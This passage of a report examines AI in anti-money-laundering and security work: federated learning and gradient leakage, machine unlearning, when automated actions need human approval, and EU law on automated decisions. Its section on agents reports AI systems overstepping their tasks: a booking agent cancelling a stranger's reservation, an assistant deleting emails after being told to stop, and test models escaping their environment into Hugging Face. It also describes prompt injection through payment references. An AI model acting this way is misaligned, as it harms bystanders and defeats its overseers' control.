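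In each round, a coordinator sends the current model to every bank. Each bank trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the parameters, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to banks with more records, and sends out the improved model for the next round.

An update can still reveal the records used to train the model. Suppose a bank has a simple model that scores customers by multiplying each figure about them by a weight and adding a constant. The bank trains it on one reported customer, the café owner, who made 11 deposits in 9 days averaging $9,800. The model estimated a 20% chance that she was a launderer, but her label is 100%, so the error is −0.8. The training signal for each weight is the error times the corresponding figure, which gives −8.8, −7.2 and −7,840. The signal for the constant is the error itself, −0.8. Dividing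 the first three signals by the fourth gives back 11, 9 and 9,800. The negative sign shows that the bank had labelled her a launderer.

Averaging over thousands of customers hides individual figures much better than averaging over a small batch, which remains risky even in complex models. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the gradients used to train neural networks.

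Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the coordinator only the total of the banks' updates. For example, one bank adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so the two cancel out in the sum. For federated training, the NSA and its partners recommend secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating jointly on hidden inputs. With secure aggregation, however, the coordinator cannot easily see which bank sent a corrupted update. It also does not limit what the finished model has memorised, and every participating bank receives that model. Differential privacy can limit memorisation, but with the drawback for rare cases described above.

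An auditor can check that the messages leaving each bank contain no raw records, then try to reconstruct records from a real model update. The second test matters more, because an update can reveal information from the records even if the files never leave the bank.

### What Aurora and Swift measured

BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), which preceded its Project Hertha, compared ways of detecting money laundering across banks. It used synthetic payments covering six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers first tried to encrypt all the data with homomorphic encryption, which lets software calculate on data without decrypting it, but the encrypted data was too large for their computers' memory of up to 70 gigabytes. They then encrypted only the identifying details and protected the payment data with local differential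 privacy, which adds noise to data before it is shared.

The table compares the results with hand-written rules at single institutions. The figures are approximate, and each row for protected or federated data uses the best model for that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than twice as many as the rules | 40% |
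| Protected data pooled in each country | 60% | Close to 80% |
| Pooled in each country, federated between countries | 70% | More than 75% |
| Fully federated between institutions | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | 75% | 80% |

The headline result, three times as many launderers found and 80% fewer false positives, comes from both replacing old rules with machine learning and working together. The fully federated system cut false positives by 40%, about as much as machine learning did inside single institutions. Its advantage in finding launderers is uncertain, because BIS says in one place that it found just under 70% of them and in another that it found twice as many as the rules did, which would be nearer 50%.

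With federated learning, each bank still sees only its own part of a criminal network, because averaging the banks' parameters does not connect their payments. Pooling the data connects them, but the banks must then send out data that may be only pseudonymous, not anonymous, even when encrypted. Protecting the data reduced detection relatively little in this test. The best model found about 80% of launderers with unprotected data from all countries, compared with 75% for the protected version.

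Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 financial institutions by training a model to spot unusual payments among ten million artificial transactions. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This is a fairer comparison than Aurora's because both models used machine learning. However, Swift's announcement gives neither the detection rates nor the false positives, so "twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The result also covers only known frauds, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would detect new ones.

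In a separate test, participants checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, and Aurora's researchers called for long pilots with real data, run alongside existing systems. So far, the evidence that federated learning helps banks comes mainly from simulated crimes.

### Removing a record after training

Sometimes a firm discovers after training a model that a record should not have been in the training data. Erasing the file is straightforward, and the NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic erasure or overwriting before a drive is reused or discarded. But erasing the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Machine unlearning tries to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record.

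Fully retraining a model without a record remains the standard way to remove that record's influence, because the new model never learns from it. A bank's own fraud detector learns from tables, so retraining it may take only hours, and the bank probably does so regularly anyway. If the bank has fine-tuned a public language model, it can discard the fine-tuned version and fine-tune the public model again without the record. Only the company that built the large model faces the cost of training it from scratch. A firm that keeps its sensitive records in a small, replaceable part of the system can therefore avoid most of the difficulty.

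Retraining a model without the café owner's file can still leave her information in use. She may also appear in the wholesaler's file or in a near-copy of her own, and other models may have learned from the first model's output. The firm needs a log that links each record to every training file and model derived from it.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes an exact method that needs less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. But if a bank has 60 confirmed launderers, splitting the data ten ways would leave about six in each model's training data.

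Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, for example by training it to get worse at predicting the unwanted record. They are quick, but may only hide the information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to reduce running costs. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still held 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers quantised them to four bits, a common step before deployment, the figure rose to 83%.

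Unlearning can even draw attention to a record. Someone who has copies of the model from before and after the removal can look for texts that the new version predicts unusually badly. Researchers recognised training texts in a similar way, by comparing a fine-tuned model with the public one. A bank that unlearns one customer's SAR should therefore withdraw every old copy of the model, including any its vendor holds.

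To check that a record has been removed, an auditor needs a second model that the firm has retrained without it. The auditor can run the same membership tests on both models, before and after any quantisation, to see whether the tests still detect the record more readily in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. If the model is small, the firm might as well use the retrained version, since making the comparison already requires the retraining that would solve the problem.

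## When is it worse to let AI act alone, and when is it worse to wait for a person?

Controls on training don't determine what the finished system is allowed to do. A fraud model trained only on approved records can still freeze the wrong account. Human approval prevents some of these mistakes, but it also delays correct actions, some of which are useless if taken a few minutes late.

### Two governments that automated accusations

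The best-documented harm comes from public benefits. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent claimants questions about any mismatch, often through an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant did not reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

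The state later reviewed the accusations from the system's first two years. Software alone had made about 40,000 of them, and about 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,600, and about 44% of those were wrong. The gap suggests that people caught some of the errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would calculate that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully declared nothing, and would demand some of her benefits back. She would then have to prove the calculation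 wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Neither system learned from data as a modern fraud model does, and Robodebt's central step was a simple division. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence about removing people from the process of making accusations than about AI. Human approval alone would not have helped much. An official who saw only Robodebt's averaged income figures would have approved nearly every debt, whereas staff had previously often asked employers for pay records. A reviewer helps when they can see evidence that the software did not use, or have time to get it.

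### Security software that cut off healthy machines

Automated security tools can also make mistakes quickly. On 2 February 2026, an outside reputation feed, which rates files as harmful or harmless, gave a harmless file a bad rating. Software from the security company SentinelOne relied on the feed and raised false alerts in several regions. The software also cut machines off from the network for customers who had switched on automatic enforcement, according to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026). The company declared the incident over just under four hours after its first public notice, but did not say how many machines were affected.

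All of these customers received the same wrong rating. Those who had a person review alerts before any response got a burst of false alerts, while some of those who allowed automatic responses lost working computers.

A larger outage followed in May at Railway, a company that runs other firms' software and rents part of its infrastructure from Google Cloud. According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account along with many others. The report gives no reason for the suspension, so it may or may not have been a security measure.

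Google restored access to the account nine minutes after the suspension, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computers and network connections had to come back separately. Railway also ran customers' software on machines outside Google. Those machines kept working at first but became unreachable once stored copies of the network's routing information expired, because the service that refreshed those copies ran on Google. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for a design that depended on a single provider.

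An organisation that calls an action reversible should ask how long everything the action affects would take to recover. InfoQ (2026) notes that spreading software over several of a provider's data centres, the usual protection, does not help when the provider suspends the whole account.

### Agents that went beyond their task

AI agents have made a different kind of mistake by taking steps that nobody had considered. The clearest case of 2026 is minor. Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, used the open-source agent OpenClaw to book morning classes at his gym. The agent found a flaw that let it book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up.

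The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved up to third. When he told the agent to put the other person back, it replied that it could not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. He then had it report the flaw to the software provider.

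Public knowledge of the case rests mainly on Andrew's account and the agent's messages to him. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that neither the gym software's developer nor Anthropic, whose model ran the agent, responded to requests for comment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, still treated the case as a warning. It described the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advises people to review and approve what agents do, particularly where other people may be affected.

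Andrew had asked a question, and the agent answered it by acting. The same mistake would do more damage in compliance work. Suppose an investigator asks an agent whether the bank is able to freeze the café owner's card, and the agent freezes it to find out, when asking for approval would have taken a few seconds. The bank could unfreeze the card within a minute, but the owner might already have guessed that she was under investigation.

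Other reports describe similar overreach. Engadget mentions an assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's emails after she had told it to stop, and *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* (The Indian Express) mentions users whose agents deleted whole codebases. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cyber-security test with some of their usual safeguards switched off left the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases show what can go wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often, because nobody has counted how many tasks agents complete without trouble.

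### How quickly intruders and payments move

One argument for letting software act alone is that intruders move quickly. They usually get into one machine first and then spread to others, and security companies call the time between the two steps breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and that intruders moved 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data began leaving the victim's network within four minutes.

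Suppose the alert about the accountant's laptop arrives at two in the morning, and the only analyst on duty has twelve other alerts to examine first. At five minutes each, the analyst reaches the laptop at three. An average intruder would have spread to other machines by half past two. The analyst may have less time than the average suggests, because breakout time is measured from when the intruder gets in, and the alert may come later.

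CrowdStrike's figures come from intrusions it observed, and because it sells automated defence, it benefits when the times are short. But the figures would have to be wrong by a large factor for an analyst who takes an hour to respond in time. A team that answers within two or three minutes has less of a problem, although no team can answer within 27 seconds.

Some attacks finish before anybody could read the alert. In an August report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes intruders who used a victim's access to AI models to send almost 200,000 requests in two minutes. Other threats leave more time. Hackers linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours after code demonstrating them was published, according to CrowdStrike (2026). That is too fast for a firm that updates its software once a month, but it still leaves time for a manager to approve an urgent update.

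Payments leave the least time for human review. In the euro area, the recipient's bank must make the money from an instant payment available within ten seconds. A criminal can then move it through several accounts before the victim notices. The payer's bank has to decide whether to stop the payment while it is in progress, because a person who reviews it the next morning can only try to recover the money.

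Commonwealth Bank of Australia handles an average of more than 20 million payments a day, or about 230 a second (CommBank, 2026). If software flagged one payment in a thousand and an analyst spent five minutes on each, the bank would need about 208 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. The bank also sends customers more than 40,000 warnings a day through its app. These warnings leave the decision to the customer and take no analyst time, but a customer whom a scammer has already convinced may ignore them.

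Security teams have a similar load. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs reports would occupy about 63 analysts. Raw data grows even faster. According to TechNadu's *Commonwealth Bank in Australia Deploys Custom AI Threat Hunter*, the bank recorded 80 million threat signals a week six years ago and now records more than 400 billion events. Most events never become alerts, and the two figures may not count the same thing, but no team could read more than a tiny fraction of either.

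A large number of alerts is a weaker reason to let AI act alone than the need to act quickly. Software could sort 3,000 alerts and leave a person to approve the 20 that call for disconnecting a machine, although nobody would then check the 2,980 it closed.

### A bank that approves rules instead of payments

The fraud agent in the Financial Stability Board's case study seems to offer the benefits of both approaches, since analysts approve its rules and the bank's fraud losses still fell by more than 20%. The Board does not name the bank, but it is almost certainly Commonwealth Bank, whose announcement of its own agent gives the same figures.

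The Financial Stability Board says the agent helped to reduce losses, but CommBank's announcement says only that its fraud detection technology "played a role" in the fall. Elsewhere, CommBank credits AI detection and prevention in general with a fall of around 20% in customers' losses between July and December 2025. The bank announced the agent in April 2026, and neither the Board nor the bank says when it started work, so it may have been running for only part of that period.

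The analysts approve each rule before it screens payments, so the bank can require human approval and still act within seconds. If an analyst spends two hours checking a rule that then screens 20 million payments a day, the review takes almost no time per payment and delays no customer.

Requiring approval delays action until an analyst decides on the agent's proposal. If a new scam takes $10,000 an hour from customers and the rule against it waits six hours for approval, customers lose $60,000 in that time. But the analysts may also stop a bad rule that would have blocked thousands of genuine payments. The published accounts don't include how long approval takes or how many proposals the analysts reject. IT Brief Australia reports that the bank also did not disclose how many analysts would use the system, what it cost or whether it had changed the number of false positives.

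The case is therefore good evidence that a bank can require approval of rules while its losses fall. It does not show what approval costs, because nobody has compared this arrangement with the same agent working alone. The bank could estimate the cost from its own logs by counting the frauds each rule would have stopped between proposal and approval, then comparing their value with the harm the rejected rules would have done.

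### A rule for deciding

The Financial Stability Board suggests that a person should approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. An organisation can make this comparison more exact if it estimates five numbers for each kind of action:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- W is the cost of a wrong action.
- c is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops.
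- D is the cost of delaying a right action.
- h is the cost of the review.

If the software acts alone, the expected cost of each action is p·W. If a person must approve it, there are three costs. Some wrong actions get past the reviewer, which costs p·(1−c)·W. The right actions wait, which costs (1−p)·D. The review itself costs h. Approval is the cheaper policy when

p·W > p·(1−c)·W + (1−p)·D + h.

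Subtracting p·(1−c)·W from both sides gives

c·p·W > (1−p)·D + h.

Letting AI act alone is worse than waiting for a person if the harm a reviewer would prevent is greater than the harm caused by the delay plus the cost of the review, and waiting is worse if it is smaller.

In the example of the accountant's laptop, using invented figures, one in five recommendations to isolate the laptop is wrong (p = 0.2), and each wrong isolation costs $500 in lost work. The reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones (c = 0.8), each review costs $20, and delaying a correct isolation costs $50,000. Review therefore prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.2 × $500 = $80 in losses per recommendation. Because 80% of recommendations are correct, it also costs an average of 0.8 × $50,000 + $20 = $40,020, so the software should act without waiting for approval.

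Closing a customer's account is the opposite case. Suppose nine in ten recommendations to close an account are wrong, close to the share of wrong alerts in the earlier example of a bank's detector. A wrong closure costs $5,000, a day's delay in a right one costs $200, and a review costs $50. The reviewer again stops 80% of the errors, which prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $3,600 of harm per recommendation. Approval costs an average of 0.1 × $200 + $50 = $70, so the bank should wait for it.

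The table adds three more actions, also with invented figures.

| Action | p | W | c | D | h | Harm prevented | Cost of approval | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0.2 | $500 | 0.8 | $50,000 | $20 | $80 | $40,020 | Act |
| Hold a payment for an hour | 0.8 | $30 | 0.8 | $3,000 | $10 | $19 | $610 | Act |
| Copy a manager's mailbox before he can delete it | 0.7 | $20 | 0.8 | $20,000 | $20 | $11 | $6,020 | Act |
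| Close an account | 0.9 | $5,000 | 0.8 | $200 | $50 | $3,600 | $70 | Wait |
| Suspend a manager | 0.3 | $100,000 | 0.6 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $2,700 | Wait |

A high error rate alone doesn't justify waiting for a person. Four in five holds in the table are wrong, but the software should place them without waiting, because a genuine payer loses an hour while a victim of fraud may lose everything in the account. Suspensions should wait for a person, even though they are wrong much less often.

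An organisation can also ask how bad the software would have to be before approval paid. Rearranging the rule gives

p > (D + h) / (c·W + D).

Human approval is worth its cost for the laptop only if more than 99% of the recommendations are wrong, and for the account if more than about 6% are. Neither conclusion depends much on the exact figures. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $100 of harm on the laptop, while a reviewer who stopped just 2% of wrong account closures would still be worth the cost. The share of errors that reviewers catch matters for the actions in between.

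The cost of delay needs the most thought. The $50,000 for the laptop could be a one-in-ten chance that the intruder spreads while the alert waits, multiplied by the $500,000 of damage that would follow. If an analyst at the next desk answers in two minutes, the chance might be one in a hundred, so delay would cost $5,000 and the software should still act without waiting. A different machine is more likely to change the answer. If the same alert concerned the server that runs a hospital's prescriptions, and cutting it off by mistake cost $500,000, a reviewer would prevent $80,000 of harm, twice the cost of the delay.

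In the café owner's case, the AI should wait for a person, even though money laundering is a serious crime. Investigators trace her payments over weeks, so another day's delay does little harm, while a sudden freeze could tip her off.

It often works better to split an action in two than to choose between letting AI act alone and waiting for a person. The software at once takes a first step that is quick and easy to undo, and a person makes the decision that can wait. For example, the software can hold a payment while a person decides whether to refuse it, or copy the manager's mailbox without opening it while an investigator decides whether anyone may read it.

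The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends that autonomous actions be narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. A narrow action gives a firm a chance to measure p, and a reversible one usually has a small W. In the same guidance, the Centre also calls for human approval of any "state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state but is easy to reverse, so the two recommendations conflict unless approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval.

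The rule has a gap for AI agents, because a firm can estimate p only for actions it has thought of. Nobody had estimated the chance that a booking agent would wrongly cancel a stranger's place, because nobody expected it to try. If a firm has no estimate for an action, the agent should therefore need a person's approval to take it, however good its average record is.

### Whose losses count

A bank that applies the rule to customer accounts may leave out most of the harm by counting only its own losses. When it wrongly closes an account, the customer may miss a rent payment or be unable to pay staff, while the bank loses a few fees. If the bank entered its own $50 loss as W instead of the customer's $5,000, review would appear to prevent only $36 of harm at a cost of $70, so under the rule the bank would close accounts without review.

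Even if a bank counts everyone's losses, a total can hide severe harm to a few people. Saving $10 for each of a million customers adds up to $10 million, which could outweigh the ruin of a few hundred people whom the system wrongly accused. Many people would reject that trade because they believe anyone facing an accusation is entitled to a hearing, whether or not it saves money. Checking every Robodebt case with an employer would have cost money, but that did not make the debts lawful.

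Some losses can't sensibly be priced. If an agent sends a whistleblower's report to the wrong manager, nobody can look up a figure for the damage to her career or to the next person's willingness to report. An organisation should settle who must approve such decisions before it calculates anything. It can then use the rule for the other decisions.

### One mistake, thousands of times

The rule treats each action as a separate event with its own chance of being wrong, but software errors tend to happen together. If a reputation feed gives a bad rating to a file that is on 10,000 of a company's computers, the software will isolate all 10,000 at once. At $500 each, that comes to $5 million, and the true cost would be higher because nobody would be left to cover for the people who cannot work. An analyst who makes a mistake usually makes it on one machine and finds out when the user calls.

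Checking more than one source helps less than it seems to. In March 2026, a Palo Alto Networks security product blocked a harmless web address because several outside feeds had wrongly labeled it malicious, according to the company's *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026). Feeds may copy from one another or rely on the same warning signs, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

The worst example of one error repeated at scale was a faulty CrowdStrike update, not a response to a threat. In July 2024, it brought down millions of Windows computers, and hospitals cancelled operations, according to Communications of the ACM. No one could have approved the update for each computer individually, but releasing it to a few thousand computers first would have exposed the fault.

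Human review also costs less per detection when many detections have the same cause. If 10,000 do, one analyst can examine the first few and stop the rest, which spreads the $20 cost of a review over all of them. A firm could let software isolate up to five machines an hour and require approval for any more. A real intruder would rarely be on more than a few machines in the first minutes, while a bad feed would reach the limit almost immediately. However, ransomware spreading to hundreds of machines would also reach the limit, and the software would then have to wait for a person before isolating more.

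### Attackers who set off the response

An ordinary error rate doesn't account for people who cause errors on purpose. An attacker who knows how a system responds can trigger that response to do harm. If software disables any account after ten wrong passwords, an outsider can lock out the whole company by entering ten wrong passwords for every employee. A dishonest competitor could get the bank's software to freeze the café owner's account by sending her a series of small payments that match a laundering pattern.

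Attackers can also target the AI model directly. In 2025, they slipped malicious instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to obtain commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, according to CrowdStrike's February report. Criminals can also write text in the payment references, emails or log entries that an agent reads, such as an instruction to close an alert. An analyst may notice the instruction if the agent only drafts a recommendation, but the instruction may work if the agent can close alerts alone.

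These tricks change p. If an attacker sets off 200 false isolations for every real one, p for the laptop rises from 0.2 to about 0.995. Approval then prevents about $398 of harm per alert and costs about $269, so the firm should switch to waiting for a person. But the attacker may want that, because the real intrusion is now one of 201 alerts in a queue. At five minutes each, one analyst would need almost 17 hours to clear them.

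## Which decisions do laws and regulators reserve for people?

An organisation can't always choose whether to automate a decision by weighing the harm from mistakes against the harm from delay. EU law restricts what software may decide about people on its own. American supervisors mostly issue guidance and hold the firm responsible for the result. The UK and Singapore allow more automation than the EU but attach conditions to particular decisions.

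### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treats this right as a prohibition, so a firm can break the rule even if nobody complains.

The rule applies only if software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Covington (2025), a law firm, explains that a decision usually has legal effects if it changes somebody's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights. Refusing an online credit application, for example, has a similarly significant effect.

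If software closes the café owner's account, it ends her contract with the bank, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Raising an alert for an analyst to read does not affect her yet. Closing the alert does not change her position, so Article 22 does not apply, even if she is laundering money and the decision lets her continue. Isolating the accountant's laptop for an hour is probably not serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but dismissing the accountant would be. The GDPR protects only human beings, so a café that is a limited company could not rely on Article 22.

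Software may take the decision alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

The contract exception is most convincing when a person could not decide in time. A bank has seconds to stop an instant payment, so it can argue that it could not run the service safely if a person had to approve each block. The argument is weak for closing an account, which can usually wait a day.

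A bank can use the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law only if a law allows the automated decision and protects the customer. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, mention monitoring for fraud and tax evasion under this exception, but they don't authorise it themselves. Consent, another exception, is of little use because a fraudster would refuse it.

If a firm relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must let the customer ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This resembles letting a system act and reviewing its decisions later, except that a case may get no human review unless the customer asks. Firms also face tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership. Payment records can reveal all three, for example through donations to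 a mosque or bills from a clinic.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

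The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low credit score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

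According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. Another score might therefore fall outside the rule if its users treat it differently. Suppose a bank buys fraud scores from a vendor, and 1,000 customers score above 90. If the bank closes 970 of their accounts, the vendor's scores are probably decisions, and the vendor needs its own exception. If analysts read the files and close 300, the score is more like one piece of evidence. The Court did not say where between those figures the line falls.

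The same reasoning could apply to a payment operator that scores accounts for many banks, as in Project Hertha. Banks in that experiment did best when they combined the operator's scores with their own data. Combining them would also make it harder to argue that the operator had made the decision.

A bank that does its own scoring has to show that its staff do more than confirm the result. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, says that a person with genuine authority to decide must actually intervene, and that a formal confirmation is not enough. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance similarly wanted reviewers to have the power to overrule the software and to do so when they should, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing.

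### Uber's automatic suspensions

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber let software deactivate the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. The Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000 for this in August 2026, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. France's regulator passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

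Uber's software checked for signs of driver fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers on this basis. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose access, and the Dutch authority says the software permanently deactivated some of them.

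The Dutch authority found that no person took part in Uber's automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the authority considered the effect significant because a driver without an account cannot take rides or earn money through Uber. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at the decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

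Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated an account without human review, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also says that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

If Uber can prove that people made every permanent decision, it will defeat the most serious finding. The fraud suspensions were short, which is relevant to whether their effect was significant, though even a few days without income matters to somebody who lives on fares. The right to dispute a suspension helps Uber less, because Article 22 treats later review as a safeguard for decisions that already fall under an exception, not as a basis for an exception.

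The figure of 126 covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions. It also weakens any claim that Uber needed automation for the low-rating cases, since 126 a year is about one every three days.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. The published summaries do not break it down between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and that there is no final court ruling. The appeal could change the amount substantially. PPC Land cites an analysis that found companies had overturned or were still challenging nearly 40% of all announced GDPR fines by value.

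A bank that automatically freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud is in a similar position to Uber, because suspicion of fraud does not exempt a decision from Article 22. But a bank may be able to rely on laws that require it to act on suspicion, and Uber had no comparable duty to police detours.

The EU has since passed a stricter rule for platforms such as Uber. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

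### Starting and ending a customer relationship

Banks will soon have a similar rule of their own. Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, published under the heading *Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024), allows firms to take decisions using automated processes or AI on certain conditions. Besides the limit on which data the systems may process, the regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to:

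- start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm
- increase or reduce the due diligence applied to a customer.

Human intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The rule applies from 10 July 2027 to banks, insurers, cryptocurrency firms, lawyers, notaries and estate agents. Nonnemann adds that some professional football clubs and agents will follow in July 2029.

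The rule covers accepting customers as well as rejecting them, which could be expensive for banks that open accounts by app. If a bank's software now approves 5,000 applicants a day and a meaningful check takes two minutes, the bank would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts just to do the checks. It would be tempted to shorten them until they were no longer meaningful.

Article 76 does not specify when a person must step in. A check meant to ensure that a decision is appropriate works best before the decision affects the customer, and the Dutch authority took that view of Uber's suspensions. A bank would find it hard to defend closing accounts automatically and reviewing the closures a month later.

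### What Article 76 leaves to software

The list in Article 76 leaves out most of the work between a payment and an investigation. Software may score transactions, raise and rank alerts, link accounts, draft reports and close alerts. If the bank in the earlier calculation let software dismiss 9,000 of its 10,790 alerts, the human-intervention condition would not apply to any of those dismissals, provided they did not change how closely the bank checked the customers.

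A person must be involved if the bank moves the café owner to a lower level of due diligence, but software alone may dismiss the alert about her eleven deposits. This boundary is odd because dismissing the alert could do more to help a launderer. The list protects customers from unfair treatment. A bank that let software close alerts carelessly could still break its duty to monitor transactions properly, which protects everyone else.

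Holding a single payment by an existing customer is also not among the decisions reserved for people, because it neither ends the relationship nor counts as an occasional transaction. If a bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, the regulation generally bars it from carrying out the payment until it has reported its suspicion. These rules fit the argument for letting software place quick holds while people make the slower decisions.

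The regulation makes a firm's compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicions to the authorities, so an agent could draft and send a report, but a named person would answer for it. Which decisions are reserved for people also depends on what firms do in practice. If a firm closes the account of every customer who scores above 90 the same afternoon, a court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning and find that the score was the decision.

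### The customer's right to an explanation

Article 76 gives people the right to an explanation of a decision and the right to challenge it, though neither right extends to suspicion reports. These rights add to the GDPR, which already requires firms to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions covered by its Article 22.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must describe the procedure it actually applied in such an assessment so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the details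 are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The bank might explain to the café owner that it would have kept her account open if her deposits had matched the turnover she declared. If she is honest, she would know to bring her till receipts, but a launderer would learn which figure to adjust. The exception for suspicion reports prevents the worst outcome, in which an explanation reveals that the bank reported her. But it also leaves an honest customer unable to challenge the report that may have led to the closure.

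### The gap between Article 22 and Article 76

The two articles overlap but differ in scope. Article 76 applies to any decision from a process involving AI, even if a person made the final choice, and its wording covers corporate customers. Article 22 covers decisions of any kind, but only if software alone made them and they seriously affect an individual.

The mismatch matters most for decisions missing from the list in Article 76, such as blocking a customer's payments for a week. Nonnemann explains that the regulation supplements the GDPR rather than replacing it, so Article 22 still applies to a serious automated block. The bank then needs an exception, and could argue that Article 76 is the law that authorises the decision because it permits firms to adopt decisions resulting from automated processes.

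The SCHUFA judgment makes this argument doubtful. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. Article 76 provides an explanation and a challenge, except where a suspicion report is concerned, and it requires human intervention only for the decisions it lists.

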